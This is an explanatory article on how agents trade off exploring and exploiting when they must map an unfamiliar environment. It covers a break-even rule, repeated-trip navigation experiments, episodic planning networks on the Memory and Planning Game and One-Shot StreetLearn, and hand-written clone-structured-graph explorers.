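# Exploration and exploitation in agents that must map an environment before they can collect reward

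## What it means to map an environment before collecting reward

Exploration and exploitation are the two ways an agent can use its time in an environment it does not fully know. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a computer program, or a commuter. It exploits when it uses what it already knows to earn reward, the number that scores its performance. It explores when it acts to learn something it can use later. An agent that starts without a map faces a conflict between the two from the first step, because it can earn little until it learns where its actions lead, and it earns nothing on the steps it spends learning.

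Suppose someone new to a city has to walk to the office every working day without a map. On the first morning, they wander until they find a route that works. Every morning after that, they can either take the same route or leave it to look for a shorter one.

The street network is the *environment*. The *state* is the junction where the agent stands, and an *action* is choosing a street that leads out of it. The *transition graph* has a node for each junction and an arrow for each street, pointing to the junction where the street ends. An *episode* is a fixed-length run of interaction, here one hour every morning, and a *task* is one goal to reach, here the office. This city has one task per episode and stays the same from day to day. Other environments have many tasks per episode, or change completely when a new episode starts. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and an *exploration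 policy* picks them to learn about the environment. *Coverage* is the share of relevant junctions or streets that the agent has visited, and it limits how much reward the agent can collect even if it uses its map perfectly.

*Planning* means using the map to work out where actions lead, including along routes the agent has never taken. Suppose the newcomer walked from home past the station to the park and on to the office on Monday, and from home past the church to the park and on to the market on Tuesday. The newcomer has never walked from home past the church and the park to the office, but planning can join the parts of that route because they are all on the map. An *oracle* is a comparison agent that has the full map from the start and always takes the best route. The difference between its reward and an ordinary agent's is the reward lost by starting without the full map, through both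 the steps used to explore and the detours that gaps in the map still cause.

### Why this is harder than choosing a slot machine

The textbook model of the conflict is the bandit problem, in which an agent has a fixed number of pulls on a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the agent should explore more when the game is longer, because settling too early on a poor machine then does more damage. The same lesson applies to the street network.

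In a bandit, the agent can reach every slot machine on every turn, and one pull yields one piece of information about that machine. Neither is true in a city, where the agent must walk to a place to learn about it. It may have to cross ten familiar streets before it reaches a junction with an untried exit. If each junction on the way offers three exits and the agent picks among them at random, its chance of making those ten moves in a row is one in 59,049. Occasional random moves are therefore a very poor way to reach the far side of a city, though they are workable for exploring slot machines. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) uses the term "deep exploration" for exploration that an agent directs over several time steps, and also calls it "planning to learn".

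The other difference helps the agent, because knowing where a street leads is useful for every trip that might use it, while knowing a slot machine's odds is useful only for that machine. A complete map of 100 junctions contains the best route for 9,900 pairs of start and destination, so an agent whose goals keep changing can still use what it learned by exploring long before it knew those goals.

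### The break-even rule

Whether exploring is worth it depends on how often the agent can use the result. Suppose each street takes one minute, and the agent earns one point for each minute left in the hour when it reaches the office. On the known route, it arrives after 30 minutes and earns b = 30 points. On a morning of exploring, it arrives after 50 minutes and earns e = 10. If it has found a 25-minute route, it earns g = 35 every later morning.

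Over n mornings, an agent that never explores collects nb. An agent that explores on the first morning and then uses what it found collects e + (n − 1)g. Exploring pays when

e + (n − 1)g > nb.

Moving the terms in n to one side gives n(g − b) > g − e. Provided that g is greater than b, dividing by g − b gives the rule:

n > (g − e)/(g − b).

In the example the right-hand side is 25/5 = 5. Over five mornings the two agents tie at 150 points, and over six the explorer leads by 185 to 180. Exploring loses 20 points once and gains 5 on each later morning, so it comes out ahead only if more than four mornings follow. The *horizon* is the number of steps or episodes left in which knowledge can still increase reward. Exploration belongs near the start of a series because each morning of delay reduces the total gain by 5 points while the loss stays at 20.

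The agent does not know g before it has explored, so the rule must use its expected value. If the chance of finding the 25-minute route is only one in five, the expected g falls to 31 and the threshold rises to 21 mornings. A small chance of success can still justify exploring if the horizon is long.

Commuters seem to get this calculation wrong. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a two-day strike in February 2014 that closed many London Underground stations and made people try other routes. Among travellers who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, those who had to deviate were about 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to be on a different route at the end of the following week. The strike added about four and a half minutes to a one-way trip for the people it diverted. Assuming that a better route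 stays useful for four years, the economists calculated that the 5% who found one would have to save 37 seconds a day to make up for everybody's lost time. The average saving was about 40 seconds a day even with the 95% who found nothing included, which implies a far larger saving for the few who switched. The four-year assumption is the weak point, since the data stop little more than a week after the strike, but the conclusion could hold over a much shorter period because the switchers saved so much more than they needed to.

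The rule treats the amount of exploration as fixed, but a real agent can also choose how much to explore. Blum and Chalasani (1993), in *An On-Line Algorithm for Improving Performance in Navigation*, studied this choice for a robot that crosses a plane full of rectangular obstacles and discovers each one by bumping into it. Let D be the straight-line distance to the target, in units of the smallest obstacle's side, and L the length of the shortest path. For a single trip, the shortest walk a deterministic strategy can guarantee is about L√D. If the robot will make n trips (n no larger than D), it walks √n times as far on the first, about L√(Dn), to find a route of about L√(D/n), which it then repeats. The first trip and the repeated trips each total about L√(Dn), so the average trip is about √(D/n) times the shortest path. Blum and Chalasani proved that no deterministic strategy can improve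 on this by more than a constant factor. A robot with 100 trips to make should therefore walk about ten times as far on its first trip as it would if it were making only one. These guarantees cover the worst possible layout, and the robot should do better in an ordinary city.

### An experiment with repeated trips

In *Utility-based on-line exploration for repeated navigation in an embedded graph*, Argamon-Engelson, Kraus and Sina (1998) tested the choice between exploring before starting a task and exploring while doing it. Their agent travels back and forth between two nodes, A and B, a known number of times, and crossing any edge counts as one step. At the start it knows only where A and B are. At each node it senses its own position and the direction of every edge there, but not where the edges end.

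The baseline agent does no deliberate exploring. It takes the untried edge that points most nearly at its target, backs up at dead ends, and afterwards sticks to the path this produces. The researchers set three explorers against one another:

- The explore-first agent searches the graph before it turns to its trips. In early tests it mapped everything, and it always did considerably worse than exploring on the job. The researchers then let it stop once it knew a path from A to B of at most four edges.
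- The random explorer follows its best known path, but at a node with untried edges it takes one of them with probability 0.3. It stops exploring under a similar path-length rule.
- The utility-based explorer considers possible detours on every trip. For each, it adds the expected cost of the current trip to the expected cost of all remaining trips if the detour reveals a new path. It takes the best detour only if the total beats repeating the best path it knows.

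The utility-based explorer in effect reapplies the break-even rule on each trip, with a smaller n each time. Its cost estimates come from tables that the researchers built by simulating searches on randomly generated graphs. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only one unexplored connection at a time.

The table gives travel costs relative to the baseline, averaged over 100 graphs of 100 nodes each. A figure below 1 means that exploring reduced the travel cost. In the "random" graphs, an edge may join any two nodes, however far apart. In the "triangle" graphs, edges join only neighbouring nodes, as streets do. Both types are sparse, with about 1% of all possible edges. The explore-first figures are approximate because they come from dividing one published ratio by another.

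| Trips | Random graph, utility-based | Random graph, explore-first | Triangle graph, utility-based | Triangle graph, explore-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 2.6 | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Whether exploration helps depends on how many trips the agent makes. At ten trips, both ways of exploring do worse than not exploring, and the explore-first agent's total travel is well over twice the baseline's. By 50 trips, the utility-based explorer is far ahead. The explore-first agent catches up as its initial search is spread over more trips, and in the triangle graphs it has drawn level by 200. The layout also strongly affects how many trips exploration needs before it helps. In triangle graphs with five times as many edges, the explore-first agent's total travel is nearly six times the baseline's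 after ten trips and still about equal to it after 200. With more edges, the agent has more streets to check, and the direct route is more likely to be good already.

In the triangle graphs, random detours did about as well as calculated ones once there were 100 trips or more, because a random turn onto a neighbouring edge keeps the agent near its route. In the random graphs, where a single edge can lead to the other side of the graph, choosing detours by their expected value was still clearly better in all but the sparsest cases.

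The researchers also varied the goals, drawing each new target at random from a set of up to 30 nodes. They expected this to favour exploring first, since a wider range of trips uses more of the map. But in dense random graphs with 30 possible targets, the utility-based explorer travelled only 0.53 times as far as the explore-first agent over 100 trips. By 2,000 trips, the ratio was 0.99. Argamon-Engelson and colleagues attribute the early lead to overlap between paths. Good paths to different targets share many edges, so even an agent with many goals can leave much of the graph unexplored. This limits the case for mapping everything first, since some edges serve hardly any goals.

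### Two meanings of "early"

Advice to explore early can mean exploring in the early steps of an episode or in the early episodes of a series, and the gains and losses from exploring must be counted differently in each case.

Exploration within an episode is worthwhile only if the agent makes up the lost reward before the episode ends. This is possible when one episode contains many tasks, as in the Memory and Planning Game, a navigation test that sets one goal after another on an unfamiliar map. Suppose an agent reaches a goal every 12 steps without a map and every 4 steps with one. If it first explores for s steps and earns nothing in that time, it catches up with an agent that doesn't explore 1.5s steps after the episode begins. An agent that explores for 40 steps therefore catches up at step 60 and stays ahead for the rest of the episode.

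Over a series of episodes, an agent can give up reward in entire episodes to explore, as the newcomer does on the first morning. Methods such as First-Explore, which switches from exploring episodes to exploiting ones, rely on this. But it works only if the environment stays the same from one episode to the next and the agent remembers what it found. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) varies the first condition experimentally by keeping a problem fixed for a block of episodes and changing the average block length. If the city changed its streets every night, nothing the newcomer learned on Monday would help on Tuesday, and exploring would make sense only if it led to reward within the hour.

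### Where an exploration policy comes from

A *hard-coded* exploration policy is one the designer writes in advance, such as the random explorer's 0.3 chance of a detour or a fixed sweep of every street. With a *computed* policy, the agent estimates the likely losses and gains from each exploratory move during the run, as the utility-based explorer does. A *learned* policy comes from *meta-training*, in which an agent practises on many environments of the same kind until it can adapt to a new one using only its memory, without changing its weights (the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts).

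The break-even rule covers only what happens after the agent arrives in the new environment. It leaves out the training that a learned policy needs beforehand, which can be by far the largest part of the total effort. That training is worthwhile only if the policy will be used in enough new environments.

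## A learned explorer: episodic planning networks in two navigation tasks

Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, gave the problem of learned exploration its present form. In each episode, their agent enters an environment it has never seen and has a fixed number of steps to complete as many tasks as it can. They compare this to a household robot that starts by cleaning the bathroom in a new home and notes where the clothes hampers are on the way, because it may have to do the laundry next.

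The study no longer reflects what AI systems can do. Its maps have little more than a dozen places, whereas newer agents search simulated houses using cameras. It is still a good starting point because its tasks are small enough for researchers to separate the contributions of memory and planning, which larger experiments tend to mix.

### The two tasks

The Memory and Planning Game takes place on a 4 by 4 grid with a symbol in each cell. The agent sees only the symbol in its own cell and the symbol it has to reach, not where either one is on the grid. It can move left, right, up or down, or choose "collect", which earns one point if the two symbols match. It then gets a new goal on the same grid. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the next one begins with a new set of symbols. The grid has the same shape in every episode, so the agent only has to find out which symbols are next to each other.

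If the next goal is equally likely to be in any of the other 15 cells, an agent that searches without revisiting a cell finds it after about eight moves on average, while an agent that knows the grid needs fewer than three. Each "collect" takes one more step, so an agent that had to search afresh for every goal would collect about 11 goals in an episode, while one that knew the grid from the start would collect more than 25.

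Each episode of One-Shot StreetLearn takes place on a new map of real streets. The researchers pick a random location in a European city and add the locations around it, nearest first, until the map contains five intersections. They then delete every location where the street merely continues, which leaves a median of 12 nodes. The agent sees a Google Street View image of what is in front of it and another image of its goal. It can turn left or right to face the next street, or move forward to the next node. Reaching the goal earns one point, after which the agent starts from a new position with a new goal. An episode lasts 200 steps.

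Each neighbourhood has about 380 possible pairs of start and goal, so the agent rarely meets the same task twice and cannot rely on repeating old routes. Unlike the grid game, StreetLearn also changes the shape of the graph from one episode to the next. The agent trained on three parts of Paris and was tested on neighbourhoods in the south-east of the city, where the streets were new to it but looked similar to those it had seen in training.

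### How the network finds a route

The *episodic planning network* chooses each move in four stages:

1. It keeps an episodic memory, which is a list with one record for each step of the episode so far. A record holds what the agent saw before the step, what it did and what it saw afterwards, so it amounts to one arrow of the transition graph.
2. It attaches the current goal to every record.
3. It applies self-attention, an operation that compares each record with all the others and updates it with a weighted mixture of their contents. The network repeats this several times with the same weights.
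4. It attaches the agent's current observation to every updated record, condenses the results into one list of numbers, and passes that to a policy network, which gives each action a probability.

If B<sub>i</sub> stands for the records after i rounds of self-attention, each round computes

B<sub>i+1</sub> = f(B<sub>i</sub> + φ(B<sub>i</sub>)),

where φ is the self-attention operation and f is a small neural network that processes each record separately.

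The repetition matters because a single comparison can only join neighbouring pieces of a route. A standard way of finding shortest routes has the same structure. It gives the goal a distance of 0 and every other place a distance of infinity, and then repeatedly applies

d(s) ← 1 + min d(s′),

where s′ ranges over the places one step from s. After k rounds, the distances are correct for every place within k steps of the goal. In the newcomer's city, the first round would mark the park as one street from the office, the second would mark the church and the station as two streets away, and the third would mark home as three. The shortest route then always leads to a place with a lower number.

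Ritter and colleagues tested whether their network had learned something similar. They froze its weights, replaced the policy network with a decoder, and trained the decoder to predict the distance between a random position and a random goal. With each extra round of self-attention, the decoder became accurate for positions farther from the goal. The improvement continued up to six rounds, although the network had used only four in training.

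The agent's performance is better evidence that the policy network uses the distances in the records than a decoder, which can show only that the records contain them. One round of self-attention was too few for full performance. Two were nearly enough in neighbourhoods with five intersections, but four had a clearer advantage over two in neighbourhoods with seven or nine, as one would expect if information about the goal has to travel further on a larger map.

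In later work, *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found that a network can appear to plan without tracing the route step by step as it chooses. They trained a small transformer, a type of network built on self-attention, to reach rewards in new grids and branching mazes. A fixed rule handled exploration, so the transformer learned only how to use a map. When the researchers hid the memories of places between the agent and the reward at the moment of decision, it still chose correctly. In the branching mazes, it seemed to have worked outward from the reward beforehand, marking the steps on the path in the memories themselves. In the open grids, it worked out coordinates and headed towards the reward, which also let it find shortcuts it had never seen.

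The episodic planning network likewise does most of its processing on the records before it takes the agent's position into account, so the two findings are compatible. But Fang and Rajan's result for open grids weakens the evidence of planning from the Memory and Planning Game. The game always uses the same grid, so a network could find shortest routes from coordinates alone. StreetLearn is a better test of planning because every neighbourhood has a different layout.

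### How task reward teaches exploration

During training, the agent earns points only for reaching goals, not for visiting new places. It learns to explore because exploring leads to more points.

The idea comes from *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016). They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of its past from step to step, on randomly generated mazes. The network had several episodes in each maze, kept its memory between them, and was trained to maximise its total reward across them. It lost 0.04 points per step and gained 1 for reaching the target, so the best strategy was to search the maze efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. Ritter and colleagues fitted this arrangement into a single episode by replacing the repeated target with a series of different goals.

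Suppose the agent is looking for a symbol it has not yet seen. In some training episodes it happens to step back onto a familiar cell, and in others onto a new one. Only a new cell can contain the goal, so stepping onto a new cell is more often followed by a point. The training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted, and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. The positions of particular symbols average out over many grids, so the agent learns a general habit of moving to unvisited cells when it has not yet seen the goal.

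This method favours exploration that leads to reward soon. The algorithm maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which a point earned k steps later counts for γ<sup>k</sup>. The researchers used values of γ between 0.9 and 0.95, so a point 20 steps away counts for between 12% and 36% of an immediate one, and a point 50 steps away for at most 8%. The agent therefore had little incentive to map streets that would only become useful late in the episode. The discount probably did little harm in these two tasks, because searching for an unseen goal and mapping the environment mostly require the same moves. It would matter more in an environment where the agent had to give up reward for a long time before a map became useful.

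### Memory without planning

In the grid game, the earlier agents tested learned to explore but not to plan. They did as well as an agent that searches perfectly for each goal and then forgets everything it has seen (the 11-goal agent in the arithmetic above). The episodic planning network took the shortest routes after only a few tasks. It needed about as many steps for each successive goal as a hand-coded agent that never revisits a state while searching and plans optimally. Training thus produced roughly the behavior that a programmer could specify in a sentence. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023) takes the simpler approach of hard-coding its exploration policy.

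The StreetLearn results show what each part of the network contributes. The LSTM, a common recurrent network, has neither an episodic memory nor a planner. Merlin and MRA, two earlier agents, have an episodic memory, but they combine retrieved memories into a weighted sum instead of relating them to one another.

| Agent | Episodic memory | Planner | Goals per episode | Steps per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
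| LSTM | No | No | 10.0 | 20 |
| Merlin and MRA | Yes | No | at most 14.5 | at least 13.8 |
| Episodic planning network | Yes | Yes | 28.7 | 7.0 |

Adding a memory gained at most 4.5 goals, and adding the planner gained at least 14.2 more. Remembering where each street leads is of little use to an agent that cannot join the streets into a route. Some of the planner's gain may also come from better exploration. Training makes an agent explore only as far as it can turn what it finds into reward, so it encourages more mapping in an agent that can use a map. The researchers measured goals and steps rather than coverage, so these results cannot separate the effect of better exploration from that of better planning. For each type of agent, the figures come from the best run of a large search over training settings.

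One-Shot StreetLearn does not require a purpose-built planner. In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) built a general-purpose memory that divides the past into chunks, uses a summary of each to pick the most relevant ones, and then examines those in detail. Their agent matched the episodic planning network on this task, though it took longer to learn, and Merlin reached only about half as many goals. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to storing sequences of steps, which preserves information about what led to what. The comparison is based on two training runs. Their agent also had to learn to reconstruct what it saw, so it did not learn from task reward alone.

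### What the last third of an episode leaves out

The episodic planning network needed 10 to 15 tasks in a new neighbourhood before its routes were about as short as possible. In the last third of each episode, it achieved 88% of the oracle's performance, give or take 2 points. When the researchers moved the trained network to neighbourhoods with seven and nine intersections, its performance relative to the oracle fell only slightly.

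Ritter and colleagues scored the last third of each episode separately to leave out the steps the agent spends exploring. Early in an episode, a long route may mean only that the agent has not yet found the goal. By the last third, it has usually seen most of the neighbourhood, so a long route is more likely to be a planning error. But the agent can still take a detour because it never tried a shorter street, so some of the missing 12% may be due to gaps in its map.

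The last-third score also doesn't count the goals an agent misses while it builds its map. Suppose an oracle reaches a goal every five steps, or 40 in a 200-step episode. An agent that spent the first two thirds of the episode only mapping, and then moved as well as the oracle, would score 100% in the last third but collect only about 13 goals in all. Another agent could get the same score and collect more than twice as many goals by exploring on the way to them.

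The episodic planning network completed about 29 tasks per episode and needed the first 10 to 15, between a third and a half of the total, to learn a neighbourhood. These tasks took up an even larger share of the steps because they were the slowest. The total of 28.7 goals reflects the time spent exploring, but it does not separate the goals lost to exploring from those lost to poor routes.

### Longer histories and language models

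The network compares every record with every other, so doubling the length of an episode quadruples the computation. In the grid game, Ritter and colleagues tried a version that compares only the 50 most recent records with the full memory, and it achieved 92% of the original's performance. Much of the later research on *in-context learning*, or learning from experience held in memory, has dealt with the same problem on a larger scale. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace this line of work from Duan and colleagues' network to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes that agent as a large transformer trained in a simulated world with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, and reports that it adapted to new ones about as fast as trained human players.

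In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) had a simulated robot search an unfamiliar house for a series of small objects. The robot saw only through its own camera and learned from reward. Its success rate rose from 23% on the first search to 43% after 15 searches in the same house. This improvement across searches appeared late in training. After 157 million steps, the robot still did no better on later searches than on the first. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, its success on the first search rose by only 2%, while its success after 15 searches rose by 10%. A learned explorer could therefore look like a failure if training stopped too early. The robot also needed to train on many different arrangements of objects, because an agent that can memorise its training houses doesn't need to learn to use its recent experience.

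*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of search, but its agent replaced every 256 steps of its history with 32 learned summaries. Its success rate was 7.5% higher than that of an agent with the full history, and it held an eighth as much in memory. Both agents improved for about 10,000 steps in a new house and then got worse.

None of these success rates directly measures how well an agent explores. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in mazes where the only reward is at the goal. Their agent visited 45% of the accessible maze, against 33% and 25% for two transformer agents, and needed about half as many steps to reach the goal or run out of time. The transformer with 33% coverage visited exactly the same places in consecutive episodes, so it gained nothing new from its extra attempts. The comparison comes after only 1.5 million training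 steps, and the transformers might have caught up later. METTA also fits the usual definition of meta-training only loosely, because part of its memory is a small neural network whose weights change during the episode. When the researchers switched those changes off, performance in the mazes dropped sharply.

Researchers have since applied the same training principle to language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports gains of 11% to 19% over ordinary reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and a simulated online shop. Its method combines reward across several episodes with written reflection on earlier attempts, so the gains may not come from the reward alone. To isolate the effect of the reward, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left out reflection prompts and other aids in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*.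 They trained a model on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and rewarded it for the number of successes in three attempts at the same problem. They tested it on mazes, which it had not seen in training.

The model trained with reward across attempts succeeded 55% of the time on its third attempt at a maze, compared with 45% for a model trained on the same games with reward for single attempts and 22% for the original model. After failing once, the model rewarded across attempts visited 4.7 new places on its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the model rewarded for single attempts and 1.6 for the original. Most of the additional exploration therefore came from practising the games, and rewarding the model across attempts added less.

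## Hand-written exploration on the same two tasks

In *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues used fixed exploration rules and a standard planning method for the grid game and One-Shot StreetLearn, so their agent had to learn only the map. After nine episodes of practice, it matched the episodic planning network in the grid game. In StreetLearn, it had no practice and collected about a quarter fewer goals than the network.

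### The clone-structured graph

The agent stores its map as a *clone-structured graph*, a transition graph whose probabilities it estimates from experience. Table T gives the probability that an action at one node leads to another, and table E gives the probability of seeing each symbol at each node. Clones are separate nodes that look the same. For example, three identical doors in a corridor would be three clones, and the agent would tell them apart by what it saw before and after each door. The grid game and StreetLearn do not need clones because every symbol and every street view is unique.

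The agent never observes directly which node it is at. It has only its list of actions, a, and observations, x, and it looks for the map that makes those observations most probable. For a given map, their probability is

P(x | a) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z<sub>1</sub>) ∏<sub>n≥2</sub> T(z<sub>n</sub> | z<sub>n−1</sub>, a<sub>n−1</sub>) ∏<sub>n≥1</sub> E(x<sub>n</sub> | z<sub>n</sub>),

where z is one possible route through the nodes and the sum covers all such routes. The agent improves the map by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. First it uses the current map to work out γ<sub>n</sub>(k), the probability that it was at node k at step n, given everything it saw earlier and later. Then it re-estimates the map as if these probabilities were counts of actual visits.

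In the grid game, where only the symbols change between episodes, the agent spends the first few episodes moving at random. After each episode, it fits a single T to all its experience so far, with a separate E for each episode's symbols. After nine episodes, or 900 steps, T was a perfect copy of the grid. Guntupalli and colleagues call the part of the map that carries over a *schema*.

From then on, the agent keeps T fixed and relearns only E. Its new estimate of the probability of symbol s at node k is

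E(s | k) = Σ<sub>n: x<sub>n</sub>=s</sub> γ<sub>n</sub>(k) / Σ<sub>n</sub> γ<sub>n</sub>(k),

which is the share of its estimated visits to node k on which it saw s.

An agent that keeps the structure needs much less exploration. Suppose it sees a star, moves right to a key and then up to a moon. It can then work out that moving left and then down from the moon leads back to the star, even though that route passes through a cell it has never visited. Sixteen cells with four moves each make 64 transitions, and the agent can fill in all of them by seeing each cell once.

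### When the agent switches to planning

At every step of the grid game, the agent first updates E. If it has not yet seen the goal symbol in this episode, it then makes the next move of its exploration policy. If it has, it uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most likely path through this kind of model, to look for the sequence of moves most likely to lead to the goal. It follows that plan only if the probability of reaching the goal is above a set threshold, and otherwise continues exploring.

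The threshold covers uncertainty about both the agent's own position and the goal's. If it were too low, the agent would set off for the wrong cells, and if it were too high, the agent would keep exploring after its map was good enough. Unlike the utility-based explorer of Argamon-Engelson, Kraus and Sina, the rule does not depend on how many steps remain. An agent with an uncertain map would still explore with five steps left, when what it learned could hardly earn any reward.

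Guntupalli and colleagues wrote three exploration policies for the grid:

- **Random moves.** The agent picks up, down, left or right at random. One move in four simply undoes the previous one.
- **Random moves limited to up and right.** The agent can no longer step straight back, and it needs at least four moves to return to any cell.
- **A fixed tour.** The agent repeats "up, up, up, right" four times.

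The tour works because the grid wraps around, so moving up from the top row leads to the bottom row. Starting at the bottom of the first column, the agent climbs to the top and steps right to the top of the second column. Its next three moves up take it through the other three cells there. It covers the third and fourth columns the same way, and the sixteenth move returns it to its starting cell after it has visited every cell exactly once. On a grid with walls, the agent would end up stuck in the top right corner.

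### What exploration cost in the grid game

With the schema already learned, the agent collected an average of 17.3 rewards per episode using random exploration and 26.4 using the tour. The episodic planning network collected about 26 after more than 10 million training episodes.

These scores make it possible to estimate how many steps each agent lost by starting without a full map. On a ring of four cells, the distances from one cell to all four, itself included, are 0, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1. The grid wraps in two directions, so the average distance across all 16 cells is 2, and the total is 32. Leaving out the agent's own cell gives an average of 32/15, or about 2.1 moves. The "collect" action brings a task to about 3.1 steps, so an agent with a full map could collect about 32 rewards in 100 steps. The steps lost are then

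steps lost ≈ 100 − 3.13 × rewards.

| Exploration in the grid game | Rewards per episode | Steps lost (estimate) | Steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 17.3 | 46 | 900 |
| Fixed tour | 26.4 | 17 | 900 |
| Learned (episodic planning network) | about 26 | about 19 | more than 1 billion |

The tour agent's time on its first task provides a check on this estimate. Seeing all 16 cells takes 15 moves. If the agent then needs an average of 3.1 steps to reach and collect the goal, its first task should take about 18 steps, which matches what Guntupalli and colleagues measured. The remaining loss of roughly two steps probably comes mostly from the task left unfinished when the episode ends. The scores also support the assumption that the grid wraps. With walls, the average task would take about 3.7 steps, and an agent that collected 26.4 rewards would have had only three steps left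 for exploring.

The 18 steps also imply that the agent completes its tour even if it passes the goal on the way. An agent that searched without revisiting cells and collected the goal as soon as it found it would finish its first task after about nine steps. But the game moves the agent to a random cell after every reward, so collecting early would interrupt the tour. Over 100 steps, the agent that postponed all reward until its map was complete did no worse than the trained network. In an episode of only 18 steps, it would have collected about one reward, and the agent that collected the goal immediately would have collected about two.

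### Trying every action in StreetLearn

A fixed tour is impossible in StreetLearn because every neighbourhood has a different layout, so the agent follows the more general rule of trying every action from every view it encounters. While doing this, it collects any goals it reaches but doesn't look for them. Once it has tried all these actions, it fits a new graph to the episode so far and takes the shortest route to each goal, replanning at every step in case the map is wrong. The agent carries nothing over from one neighbourhood to the next.

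After exploring, the agent needed an average of 4.8 steps per goal, which is optimal. But it collected only 21.7 goals per episode, compared with 28.7 for the episodic planning network. At 4.8 steps per goal, a full map would allow about 42 goals in 200 steps. The same arithmetic as before gives

- 200 − 21.7 × 4.8 ≈ 96 steps lost by the hand-written explorer, and
- 200 − 28.7 × 4.8 ≈ 62 steps lost by the learned one.

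These are estimates of lost reward, not exactly of the time each agent spent exploring. The hand-written agent must have explored for more than 96 steps, because it collected some goals while exploring. The learned agent's 62 steps include poor routes as well as exploration. It lost about eight of those steps in the last third of the episode, when it had mostly finished exploring and performed at 88% of the oracle's level.

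Trying every action takes many steps. Ritter and colleagues report roughly 380 pairs of start and goal for each neighbourhood, which correspond to about 20 views, since 20 × 19 = 380. With three ways to move from each view, the agent has about 60 actions to test. Testing them takes as many steps as the learned explorer loses in total, and the agent also has to walk back through familiar streets to reach the actions it hasn't tried.

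An agent that knew that turning left always undoes a right turn could skip a third of these tests. The hand-written explorer assumes nothing about what each action does in a new neighbourhood. The trained network could have learned what turning does, because its actions had the same effect in every neighbourhood it practised on. It could also have learned to read the images for clues about the layout, whereas the hand-written explorer received each view as an arbitrary string of characters.

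Exhaustive exploration would do better in longer episodes. Once the hand-written agent has finished exploring, it collects one goal every 4.8 steps. If the learned agent continued at 88% of that rate, its seven-goal lead would shrink by 0.025 goals per step and disappear after another 280 steps, so the hand-written agent would be ahead in any episode longer than about 480 steps. But the learned agent might fill the gaps in its map in that time and get closer to the optimum.

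### Whether the StreetLearn scores are comparable

Ritter and colleagues gave the point on arrival at the goal, whereas Guntupalli and colleagues list a separate "collect reward" action. If their agent had to use a step on this action for every goal, it used 21.7 steps per episode that the trained network did not need, enough for about 4.5 more goals at 4.8 steps per goal. The agent would then have lost about 74 steps to exploration instead of 96, and the difference in rules would account for most of its seven-goal deficit.

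The figure of 4.8 steps matches the optimum for the version without a collect action, so either the two teams used the same rules in practice or the figure leaves out the collecting step. The learned explorer is ahead in both cases, but its advantage could be anywhere from about two and a half to seven goals.

Guntupalli and colleagues report a score of 21.7 ± 3.7 over 100 episodes and call the 3.7 a standard error. That would mean a standard deviation of 37 goals between episodes, which is hardly possible when a full map allows only about 42 goals. The 3.7 is more likely to be the standard deviation, in which case the average is quite precise.

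Even at 21.7 goals, the hand-written explorer outscored several trained agents. The strongest of Ritter's earlier agents reached 14.5 at most. Lampinen and colleagues trained a Transformer-XL, a general-purpose network that can look back over the whole episode, and it reached 19.9. Their own agent reached 26.8. Trained agents therefore beat the exhaustive rule only when they also had a memory suited to the task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained agents, though, because they had to learn to recognise places from images.

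### What the designer supplied

In the grid game, the trained network practiced for more than a million times as many steps as the hand-written agent. Not all of that difference comes from learning to explore, because the network also had to learn how to use its memory, how to plan and what the "collect" action does. Guntupalli and colleagues gave their hand-written agent a planning algorithm, a rule to collect only on the goal symbol, and the assumption that the grid keeps its structure from one episode to the next. The agent used its 900 steps only to learn that structure.

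The tour depends even more on the designer's knowledge. Both hand-written policies in the table used the same schema and planner, so the difference of 9.1 rewards per episode comes entirely from knowing a good order in which to visit the cells. Anyone who can write down that order must already know the layout that the agent took 900 steps to learn, so they could have written down T as well. A program could instead search the learned graph for a tour, which is easy with 16 nodes, and the designer would then need to supply only the search method.

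A policy written for one layout can also fail on a very similar one. On a wrapping 5 by 5 grid, repeating "up, up, up, right" takes the agent through four of the five cells in each column. After 20 moves it is back where it started and repeats the same path, so it never reaches the other five cells. Random moves are much slower, but they would eventually reach all 25.

Guntupalli and colleagues also built a larger 3D environment by joining four rooms, with some one-way passages. A random walk covered it poorly, so they wrote a procedure that always headed for the nearest of the transitions the agent had tried least. It covered the whole environment in about 10,000 steps, which was enough to recover the complete map when the agent already had schemas for the individual rooms. Without the schemas, even 30,000 steps were too few. But the procedure relied on the agent's true position, which an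 agent exploring on its own would have to infer. The researchers suggest that an agent could instead use its schemas to choose the moves that would best help it infer its position. Later work on clone-structured graphs takes up this approach.

### When training pays for itself

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that meta-training requires extra data and that the agent may do worse in environments unlike those it trained on. They give the example of a cooking robot, which could still be worth meta-training because it has to find its way around a different kitchen in every home.

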